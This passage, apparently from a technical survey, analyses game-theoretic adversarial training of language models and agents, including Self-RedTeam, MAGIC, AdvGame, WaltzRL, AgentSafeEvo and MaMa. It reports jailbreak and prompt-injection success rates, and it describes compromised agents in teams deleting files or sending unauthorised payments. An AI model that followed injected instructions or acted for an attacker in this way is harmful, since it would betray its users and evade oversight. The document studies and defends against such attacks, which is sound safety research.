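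This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1, but it assumes that a perfect defender is available. A real network may be unable to classify every prompt correctly. Suppose r_harm and r_refusal add up to 1, and the best network can guarantee an expected score of only 0.8 on its worst prompt. Then the earlier limit applies, and an equilibrium defender might comply with a harmful request up to 10 per cent of the time.

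### An optimal reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues avoid the problem of random replies by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must reply optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their method, also called MAGIC, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. They assume that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, with a score of at least 0, and prove that every reply the defender might give in such an equilibrium is safe.

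For any prompt, let M be the highest score a reply can get. A safe reply scores at least 0, so M is at least 0. A defender that sometimes gave a reply scoring less than M could raise its average by giving one that scores M instead. An optimal defender therefore gives only replies that score M, and all of those are safe.

In the two-prompt game, this rules out both the coin toss and the refusal to discuss cleaning products. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If the defender always gives a reply with the highest score, and safe replies outscore unsafe ones, the defender is safe. The proof doesn't use the attacker's strategy or require the game to be zero-sum, so it also holds for a defender that became optimal without training against an attacker.

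The theorem tolerates small errors better than Theorem 1 does, provided the errors are small on every prompt. If the defender's expected score on a prompt is within ε of M, and unsafe replies score −1, then the probability p of an unsafe reply to that prompt satisfies p(1 + M) ≤ ε. So p is at most ε, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it can be one half.

Training, however, measures the average score over the prompts the attacker sends. If a prompt comes up once in a million times, the defender can fail on it every time and lose at most two millionths of a point from its average score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by alternately training the defender against a frozen attacker and the attacker against a frozen defender.

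The attacker matters in practice because nobody can train a defender on every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. A good attacker directs training towards prompts on which the defender still does badly, and developers rely on the defender to generalise from those to the rest.

An equilibrium attacker may not help much with this, because it can settle on a single prompt, as in the two-prompt game. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore reward their attacker for writing prompts that differ from its earlier ones.

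### Circling the equilibrium

Training a network on one kind of prompt also changes its replies to others, which can give the defender a reason to reverse what it has learned. It would have no such reason if it could adjust its reply to each prompt separately. Suppose the defender cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar, so it must refuse both kinds or answer both. The attacker then gains by sending harmless prompts when the defender refuses too often, and harmful ones when it refuses too rarely.

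In a simple model of this contest, x is the defender's refusal rate minus its equilibrium level, and y is the attacker's share of harmless prompts minus its equilibrium level. On a suitable scale, the payoff is xy, which the attacker tries to maximize and the defender tries to minimize. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0.

If both sides take a gradient step of 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The sum of the new squares is

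(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The two sides spiral away from the equilibrium even though each always moves in the direction that would improve its own payoff fastest.

Small changes to the method produce different results. The table assumes a starting point of x = 1 and y = 0.

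| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both sides step at the same time | 1.64 |
| The sides take turns | Within a few per cent of 1 |
| Both sides take optimistic steps | 0.61 |
| Average of the positions in the first row | 0.26 |

*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that the first two patterns hold for a wider class of games, with simultaneous steps diverging and alternating steps cycling. An optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing the opponent's next move from its last. A result in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) implies that this method converges exponentially fast on xy for any step size below 0.5.

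The xy example shows that two learners can each follow their own gradient correctly and still move away from the equilibrium. Self-RedTeam updates both roles together, while MAGIC alternates between them. We can't predict how either will behave from this example, because their payoffs depend on a network's weights in a much more complicated way than xy.

### Averages and final models

The oldest remedy is to average the players' positions over time, as in the last row of the table. The average can approach the equilibrium even while the players circle it. Longer planned runs need smaller step sizes, because otherwise the players spiral outward and their average eventually moves away from the equilibrium too. More generally, the earlier result on regret implies that if both players in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their average strategies approach equilibrium.

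Zheng and colleagues apply this to language models. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which is the sum of what the attacker and the defender could each gain by switching to a best response. For their averaged policies, the gap after T rounds is at most

√(2 ln X / T) + √(2 ln Y / T),

where X is the number of possible prompts, Y is the number of possible replies and scores lie between −1 and 1. Because the bound depends only on the logarithms of X and Y, it is surprisingly small. With prompts of 20 tokens and replies of 100, about 450,000 rounds would bring the gap down to 0.1.

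The bound is hard to apply to real training because Zheng and colleagues assume that both sides find the exact optimum of their training objective in every round. For the attacker, this means correctly adjusting the probability of each of the 10⁹⁴ prompts. Real training samples a few thousand prompts and changes the weights in a direction that seems to help. The bound does not limit the size of the error this introduces.

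The theorem also concerns the average of all the policies produced during training. Averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour, so to use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every version of the defender and choose one at random for each conversation. The practical version of Zheng and colleagues' method instead returns the final attacker and defender, to which the theorem does not apply.

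*A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) explains that an analysis of averages cannot distinguish learners that settle down from learners that keep cycling. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary point in a cycle may release a model that is weak against an attack it used to resist.

Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose latest strategies converge. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) builds on a general way to turn a method whose average strategies converge into one whose latest strategies also converge. In each phase, the players play close to the running average, so their latest strategies converge with it. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best possible speed of convergence is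 not fully understood even for simple zero-sum games. All these results are about players who adjust their strategies directly, and none covers training a large network's weights.

### One set of weights for both sides

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory, but every update to the attacker also changes the defender. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two updates interfere. When an attack succeeds, training makes it more likely while also trying to remove the weakness it exploited. Training steers the model away from prompts that fail, so the attacker may learn to avoid attacks the defender handles well without finding stronger ones.

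Their mathematical argument leaves out the instructions, which allow the same weights to behave differently in the two roles. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore represent a strong attacker and a strong defender at once. But there is evidence that the roles affect each other in training. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker in some Llama models began refusing to write attacks, although this happened in fewer than 10 per cent of the saved versions. La Malfa and colleagues trained separate sets of additional weights for the two roles, and their attackers succeeded against the same untrained models more often than Self-RedTeam's (35 versus 18 per cent for the smaller model and 24 versus 9 per cent for the larger).

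At an equilibrium, the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy while the defender's stays fixed. Training with shared weights never tests this condition, because each update changes both players. The weights can stop changing because the attacker's and defender's updates cancel, even though a separately trained attacker would still find a weakness.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game written out as a table in time polynomial in the table's size. General games are harder to solve, and Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium in them is PPAD-complete.

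PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. These problems resemble searching for a dead end in an enormous network of one-way streets, where at most one street leads into each junction and at most one leads out. A route that starts at a junction with a way out but no way in must end somewhere, but it may be too long to follow, and there may be no shortcut. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would make every problem in PPAD fast to solve, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

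*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* cites a 2009 proof by Chen and colleagues that finding approximate equilibria of games that are not zero-sum is PPAD-complete even with only two players.

Extra rewards make some attacker–defender games non-zero-sum. MAGIC, for example, gives the attacker a bonus for correct formatting without reducing the defender's reward. But this does not make finding an equilibrium PPAD-hard. Since the defender sees the prompt before it replies, an analyst with a complete payoff table could find the best reply to each prompt and then the attacker's best prompt in a single pass. This is impractical because the table would have 10⁹⁴ rows.

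PPAD-completeness is a more serious problem for agents that act without seeing each other's choices and have partly conflicting aims, such as the sellers and negotiators in earlier examples. It means that no known training method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium quickly in every such game. This is a worst-case result, and many individual games are easy to solve.

### Adding best responses one at a time

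Developers can also start with a small table of attackers and defenders and expand it. Marc Lanctot and colleagues described the general method, called policy-space response oracles, in 2017. It extends the empirical analysis described earlier. An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best response, which for language models would be a training run. Developers first test a few attackers against a few defenders and solve the resulting table for an equilibrium. They then train a new attacker against the equilibrium mixture of defenders and a new defender against the equilibrium mixture of attackers. They add both to the table, solve it again, and repeat the process until neither side gains from further training.

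In the two-route game, for example, the table contains only routes 1 and 2, and its value is 2. Suppose there is also a third route, where an unopposed attack does harm of 10. The attacker's best response to the current defender is to take route 3. Once the table includes this attack, the attacker uses it every time and the value rises to 10. The defender's best response is then to guard route 3.

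Once both options are in the table, the defender guards route 1 with probability 0.375 and route 3 with probability 0.625. The expected harm from an attack is then 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 on route 1 and 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 on route 3. The defender leaves route 2 unguarded because an attack there causes a harm of only 3. Neither side has a better option to add, so the procedure stops at the true equilibrium after adding one option for each side.

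If the oracles are exact and the game is finite, the procedure always ends at an equilibrium of the full zero-sum game, though in the worst case it may have to add every possible policy first. Unlike training against only the latest opponent, it keeps older attackers in the table, so a defender that becomes weak against them scores worse. Each new policy requires its own training run and tests against all the others.

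With language models, the oracle is never exact. If the search for an attacker had missed route 3, the procedure would have stopped in the first round, wrongly indicating that no attacker could exploit the defender.

### What a trained attacker can measure

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure exploitability. Developers can freeze the defender, train an attacker against it and record the attacker's gain, as Littman did with his soccer programs. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on exploitability, but this gain is only a lower bound, like the gains measured in restricted games, because a better attacker may exist.

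Measuring the Nash gap requires a best response for each side. If training finds weaker responses, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. A measured gap of zero can therefore mean either that the players are in equilibrium or that training failed to find better responses.

For example, Wen and colleagues used 320 harmful requests to test attackers from different stages of MAGIC's training against defenders from different stages. They found that it became harder for the attackers to make progress as training went on, and concluded that the game had gradually reached an equilibrium. But all these attackers came from the same training process. Five attack methods from outside it succeeded against the trained defender in 11 to 55 per cent of cases.

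According to the paper's own theorem, no attack would succeed against a defender in subgame-perfect equilibrium. A different judge model scored the outside attacks, so some of the apparent successes may be disagreements between judges, but this is unlikely to explain a 55 per cent success rate. More plausibly, the attacker and defender had stopped improving against each other while other weaknesses remained.

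Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training was moving the defender towards the safe region that the theory predicts, because its rate of harmless replies settled near 100 per cent during training. That is possible, but the rate covers only replies to the defender's own attacker and to the training prompts.

Testing more random prompts does not solve the problem. If 320 independently drawn prompts all received safe replies, a developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way was below 1 per cent. But that rate is an average, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. If only one in 10¹⁴ of the possible 20-token prompts produced an unsafe reply, there would still be about 10⁸⁰ of them, and a million random tests would almost certainly find none.

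A lower bound is still useful because one successful attack refutes a claim that the defender is safe on every prompt and gives developers something to train on. Developers can make the bound more informative by using attackers with separate weights, different training methods and increasing amounts of computation, and reporting the strongest result. If the attackers' success keeps rising with computation, the true exploitability is probably higher than the latest measurement. A plateau across very different methods is better evidence of robustness, though an untried method may still succeed.

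An upper bound requires an argument that covers all of the attacker's options. In the route game, a developer can check all three routes. For a language model, the developer would need either a game with few enough prompts to test them all or a proof about how the network responds to untested prompts.

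## How much safer do models and agent teams become when an attacker is built into the process?

Without such a proof, developers have to judge a trained defender by attacking it. Several groups have trained language models against attackers that learn alongside them. They mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output or action the attacker wanted. These rates fell in nearly every test, often by half or more. It is less clear how much the learning attacker contributed, because the training usually changes several other things too.

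### One model on both sides

Liu and colleagues train Self-RedTeam's single model in rounds:

1. The model receives a seed request and instructions to act as the attacker. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. It reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
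3. The same model receives the rewritten request, now with instructions to act as the defender. It cannot see the attacker's reasoning, and it also reasons in private before it replies.
4. WildGuard, the judge model, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. A policy-gradient step adjusts the shared weights, using both roles' rewards for harm and refusal.

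Training on these rewards alone made the largest model worse at ordinary conversation, so the main version also trains on 30,000 ordinary examples with answers from the original model.

The headline result is that attack success fell by up to 95 per cent. That figure matches one test of Llama 3.1 8B, in which the success rate of undisguised harmful requests fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. Across nine measures, each of the four models that had already had standard safety training showed an average relative improvement of between 33 and 45 per cent.

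Three of the nine measures behind those averages are refusal rates that started between 86 and 97 per cent, so they had little room to rise. The other six measure attack success, which fell by an average of between 48 and 66 per cent.

Many attacks still worked after Self-RedTeam training. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the largest model tested, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74 to 37 per cent. The success rate of PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a single prompt until it works, fell from 22 to 11 per cent. X-Teaming, in which language models plan an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helped less against X-Teaming.

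### Changing the judge

All these rates depend on the judge used to label replies as harmful. When Liu and colleagues trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, but still scored the results with WildGuard, eight of 11 safety measures improved further. Exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors should not have improved the WildGuard scores unless the two judges make the same mistakes.

Two other groups have since tested the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen 2.5 7B with their own judges: Wen and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, and Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

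| Collection of attacks | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues, judged by GPT-4o | Wen and colleagues, judged by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86 → 49 | 70 → 41 | 70 → 44 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 30 → 18 | 39 → 22 | 37 → 26 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 28 → 16 | 32 → 17 | 36 → 24 |
| DAN, role-play prompts collected online | 39 → 22 | 36 → 36 | 33 → 32 |

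Most of the improvement remains when the judge changes. On WildJailbreak, the relative fall is between 37 and 43 per cent in all three columns. The improvement on DAN disappears in both outside tests, perhaps because the scoring or the saved versions of the model differed.

The measured risk that remains after training can also depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues used both Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o to score replies to HarmBench's plain harmful requests. For the original Qwen 2.5 7B, the two judges gave similar attack success rates of 25 and 26 per cent. For the version trained with MAGIC, the rate was 1.9 per cent with Qwen3Guard and 13.4 per cent with GPT-4o.

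Qwen3Guard supplied the reward in MAGIC's training, so the defender may have learned to satisfy that judge. This cannot fully explain the gap between judges, because Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a similar gap, with a rate of 4.7 per cent when Qwen3Guard is the judge and 19.4 per cent when GPT-4o is. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may share blind spots. The judge's instructions also matter. When Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge on plain HarmBench requests, they found a rate of only 12 per cent for the same original model. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore a poor way to rank methods.

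### Separate attackers and different rewards

MAGIC gives the attacker its own weights and trains the two sides in turn. An ordinary Llama model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning in these examples. The attacker and defender then train on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds.

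Paulus and colleagues also use separate models, but train them at the same time. Their method, AdvGame, abandons the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, they argue, the attacker has too easy a way to win, which is to make the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish is neither a safe answer to a harmful request nor a useful answer to a harmless one, so the defender loses, but it learns nothing about real attacks. AdvGame rewards the attacker only for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other:

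| Seed request | The defender gains from | The attacker gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Giving safe information on a related subject | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the defender to avoid the request |

The judge picks the better of two replies to the same prompt instead of scoring each one, and training makes that reply more probable relative to the other. Paulus and colleagues chose this design because language models are better at comparing two replies than at scoring them consistently.

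The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam assumes a zero-sum game, so it does not cover AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues show instead that their game has a single equilibrium, because each side pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If training could set the probability of every reply separately, the defender would give reply y in equilibrium with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

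where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With their value of β = 0.1, training divides the odds of a reply that earns one point less than another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An unsafe reply that the original model might have given becomes much rarer, but its probability never reaches zero.

In their tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against most attacks:

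| Per cent | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

The exception is GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense to a human, whereas AdvGame's attacker writes only ordinary language. AdvGame also did less well on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate of DAN prompts fell only from 49 to 42 per cent, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 99 to 70 per cent. Paulus and colleagues attribute the second drop to a weaker attacker, which failed to produce enough difficult harmless requests for the defender to train on.

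MAGIC's results for Qwen 2.5 7B are also better than Self-RedTeam's. With Qwen3Guard as judge, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 70 to 20 per cent, and the model still answered 97 per cent of the harmless requests. Multi-turn attacks remained a weakness. With up to ten attempts at each harmful request, X-Teaming succeeded at least once on 95 per cent of requests before training and 85 per cent after. The MAGIC and AdvGame papers did not test each other's defenders, so these results do not show which is safer.

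### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

All three groups also trained a defender without an attacker that learned to attack better. Liu and colleagues used a fixed collection of attacks, Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to follow the required format, and Wen and colleagues froze their attacker after its initial fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against the resulting defenders. The rows come from different models and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

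| Method | Fixed attacks or attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| AdvGame, Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| MAGIC, Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.7 | 19.8 |

In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker was harder to attack than the one trained with the full method, in which the attacker also learns. But it answered only 81 per cent of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, compared with 95 per cent for the full method, and won 23 per cent of comparisons of general conversation, compared with 33 per cent. Training against a learning attacker seems to have made the defender more useful but somewhat less resistant to attack.

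Attack success is easy to reduce if usefulness does not matter. LifelongSA is an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender. When Paulus and colleagues tested its defender, a version of Llama 3 8B, only 0.1 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the model answered just 11 per cent of the harmless requests in the same collection.

In AdvGame, two other design choices mattered more than the attacker's learning. When the judge scored replies one at a time, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5 to 31 per cent. Training rewards looked better with this judge, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit its scores. AdvGame also generates its training games with a moving average of the models' recent weights. Without that average, attack success rose to 50 per cent. One plausible reason is that training becomes unstable when two models react to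 each other's every change, as in the simple game where both sides spiral away from equilibrium. The theorem about averaging strategies does not explain the improvement, however, because AdvGame averages weights.

Self-RedTeam has a similar trade-off. Removing the 30,000 conversational examples lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B from 37 to 27 per cent, but it also lowered the model's win rate in conversational comparisons with GPT-4o from 38 to 21 per cent. With the private reasoning removed as well, the attack success rate was 31 per cent and the win rate was 38 per cent, so the simpler method was arguably better on this model. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the version without private reasoning answered only 53 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 94 per cent for the main version.

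There is better evidence that a changing defender makes attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and 86 per cent of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender does change, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. This supports Jaques's complaint about searching for attacks on an unchanging model. A changing defender may not be enough, though, because Zheng and colleagues found that their attacker still settled into a single pattern without a reward for variety.

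Training on online attacks through self-play also took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training on fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared once both versions included the conversational examples.

### A partner instead of an opponent

A second model can also help the defender directly. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, which trains one agent to talk to the user and another to give it feedback. Both start as Llama 3.1 8B. The feedback agent reads the first reply and labels it as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal or as satisfactory. If there is a problem, it explains what to change, and the conversation agent writes a new reply.

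The conversation agent earns 1 for a reply that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is

R(revised reply) − R(first reply),

which is 1 if the feedback repaired a bad reply, −1 if it spoiled a good one and 0 if it made no difference. This part counts only if the feedback agent also labelled the first reply correctly. Both agents therefore gain from a better answer. As the conversation agent improves, fewer replies need repair and the feedback agent has less to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues train the feedback agent alone before they train the two together.

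The table compares the result with simpler arrangements. It shows how often WildJailbreak attacks succeeded and what share of harmless requests the system refused in OR-Bench, a collection of requests that models often refuse by mistake.

| Per cent | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Original model with a separate safety filter | 16.0 | 48.7 |
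| Two untrained agents | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| One agent trained alone | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Ordinary training of a single agent produced most of the improvement. It cut attack success by 26 percentage points and mistaken refusals by 33, and WaltzRL cut them by a further 9 and 2 points. Training both agents still helped. When Zhang and colleagues froze the conversation agent and trained only the feedback agent, 8.1 per cent of attacks succeeded and the system refused 22 per cent of the harmless requests.

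Unlike the attacker in Self-RedTeam, the feedback agent stays in use after training. It intervened on only 6.7 per cent of general requests, so most users would wait little longer for an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker now has to fool both agents. But they took the attack prompts for both training and testing from fixed collections, so it is unclear how well the two agents would resist an attacker that had practised against them.

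### Attacks through tools

The models discussed so far only write replies. Agents with tools also face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, as the fraudster did with the invoice. ARLAS, a method that Zizhao Wang and others published in October 2025, trains an attacker to plant such instructions in the pages an agent sees during web tasks, and trains the agent to ignore them. Liu and colleagues classify ARLAS as population-based training, in which a model practises against a collection of opponents rather than only the latest one.

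ARLAS's attacker works within tasks that the researchers supply. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker write the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. The attacks can therefore come from a malicious user, a misleading tool or a planted instruction. The attacker and defender are both versions of Qwen3 8B.

The defender attempts each task several times. For each attempt, it earns +1 if it stays safe and −1 if it doesn't, plus another +1 or −1 depending on whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

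With this reward alone, the attacker could favour tasks on which the defender fails every time. The defender's training method, GRPO, learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it earns the same. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks with mixed results. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i and σ̄ is the average over the tasks from the same seed, the weight is

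wᵢ = 1 + λ(σᵢ − σ̄) / max |σⱼ − σ̄|,

where the maximum is over those tasks and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the attacker writes two tasks from a seed. The defender earns −2 in all four attempts at one, and 2, 2, −2 and −2 at the other. The standard deviations are 0 and 2, and their average is 1. The hopeless task gets a weight of 1 − λ and the mixed one a weight of 1 + λ. The same weights apply to the attacker's training, so it has less to gain from hopeless tasks.

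The comparison below includes a defender trained against a fixed attacker, which kept writing new tasks but did not learn to write more effective ones. AgentHarm scores the harm done, and the other tests measure the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
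| MCP Security Bench | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| AgentDojo | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

On Agent-SafetyBench, the learning attacker accounts for about 8 of the 13 points between the last two columns, and the weights account for the other 5. The learning attacker made almost no difference to attack success on AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks with 629 security tests (*AgentDojo*, 2024). However, the defender trained against it completed 67 per cent of its legitimate tasks while under attack there, compared with 61 per cent for the defender trained against the fixed attacker and 54 per cent for the original model. It also improved on two of three tests of general ability with tools, so it did not become safer simply by doing less.

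The defender looks much less secure against the attacker it trained with. Wang and colleagues ran the final attacker on 100 seeds not used in training. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time against the original Qwen3 8B and 50 per cent of the time against the final defender. The 50 per cent rate is well above any attack success rate in the last column of the table, and a better attacker might succeed more often. Training also made the attacker more dangerous to other models. Its success rate against GPT-5, which it had not trained against, rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

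Stronger adaptive attacks have broken published defences that did well against fixed attacks, as *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports for prompt injection. More recent projects, such as *CoER* (2026) and *AdvSim2Real* (2026), therefore also train agents against adaptive injections.

### Teams with a compromised member

In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) look for designs that keep a team of agents safe even when some members start working for an attacker. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game. The designer moves first, choosing the agents, their instructions, their tools and who may send messages to whom. The adversary sees the design and replaces the instructions of up to ε agents with its own. It cannot change the tools or the lines of communication.

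Let q be the quality of the team's work and s its safety. The designer chooses the design a to maximise

E[q(a) + η s(a′)],

where a′ is the same team after the adversary has made the replacements that reduce expected safety the most, and η is the importance of safety relative to quality. Quality counts only when nobody interferes. An attack that ruins the team's work without causing harm therefore costs the designer nothing in this model. In the main experiments, η and ε were both 1, so the adversary controlled one agent.

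MaMa uses language models to search for a good team design, without training any of them. GPT-5.1 proposes a team. Qwen3 32B then makes 25 attempts to attack it, building on the attacks that worked best. GPT-5.1 receives the five most damaging attacks, along with comments on the quality of the work, and revises an earlier design. After a fixed number of rounds, the procedure returns the design with the highest total score. MaMa therefore only approximates the best response in the formula, using the most damaging attack that Qwen3 32B found in its 25 attempts.

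The agent teams ran on Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model rated safety from 1 to 5 (safest), and its ratings closely matched human ratings of 50 sample runs. The original teams already had common safeguards, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. The table gives the average over the five least safe runs or most damaging attacks.

| Task | Original team, no attack | Original team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked |
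|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

One compromised agent was enough to make the original teams delete a user's files or send unauthorised payments. MaMa's designs usually prevent this by dividing authority. Often one agent must request an action, another draft it and a third approve it, so an adversary that controls only one agent cannot act alone. The quality of the work stayed about the same or improved.

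The same judge guided the search and scored the results, but Nöther and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on it. They gave the adversary a specific harmful action to bring about, and a fixed rule checked whether it had happened. In travel planning, the adversary succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the original team and 17 per cent against MaMa's. Its success rate fell from 39 to 15 per cent for the personal assistant and from 47 to 25 per cent for writing code. An existing defence, which adds agents that watch for harmful actions and stop the run, helped much less in all three tasks.

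The designs also gave some protection against an attack that MaMa had not prepared them for, in which the adversary plants instructions in tool results. The attack's success rate fell from 21 to 1 per cent in travel planning and from 46 to 24 per cent for the personal assistant. In coding it hardly changed, from 10.3 to 9.7 per cent, so a team designed to contain a malicious agent may still have little defence against bad information that reaches an honest one. Marking tool results as data and telling the agents to ignore any instructions inside them brought the coding rate down to 7.9 per cent.

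Most designs stayed fairly safe with up to three compromised agents, although MaMa had designed them to withstand only one. Beyond three, safety often dropped steeply, since the adversary could then control more than half of the team. When MaMa designed the personal assistant to withstand three compromised agents instead of one, the quality of its work fell from 3.4 to 1.5 out of 5, while its safety score rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

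The models in all these experiments are far behind the best ones of December 2026. The trained defenders had between 3 and 14 billion weights, and stronger models may start out safer and have less to gain from training. Better models may also make better use of a safe design. MaMa's personal-assistant team scored 4.6 under attack with GPT-5 mini, compared with 3.75 with Llama 3.3. But the adversary was still Qwen3 32B, which Nöther and colleagues chose because other models refused. A more capable adversary might find attacks that Qwen3 missed.

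## Can unsafe actions be caught at run time by solving a game?

Training and careful team design make harmful actions rarer but don't eliminate them, so developers can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Control engineers, who design the software that steers aircraft and robots, call such a check a safety filter. It allows a proposed action if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a different one.

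The filter has to account for more than an action's immediate effects. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision at once, but it can make one unavoidable a few seconds later. Similarly, a chatbot might tell a child to put food in a bowl without specifying a microwave-safe one, which could cause harm when the child heats the food.

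### The worst margin

The designer first defines a failure set, which contains every state that must never occur, and a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s onwards if the agent acts as safely as it can. If V(s) is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the recursion for a world without an opponent:

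V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst margin is either the present one or the worst one still to come. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large gain can make up for a loss. Here a single failure makes the value negative, however well everything else goes.

Often the next state also depends on something the agent does not control, such as another person's choice or a disturbance d. The recursion then becomes a zero-sum game:

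V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a, min over d of V(s′)}.

Rufus Isaacs developed this kind of equation at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The opponent picks d after the agent picks a, like the follower in a Stackelberg game. The filter allows a proposed action if V(s′) is at least 0 for every d. Otherwise, it uses the action with the highest guaranteed value.

### A budget and an uncertain bill

Suppose an agent has $100 to run a website for three days. Each day it can buy something, wait, or cancel its hosting for a fee of $15. If the hosting is still active at the end of a day, the agent gets a bill for $10 to $30. The agent fails if its balance goes negative, so the margin is the balance.

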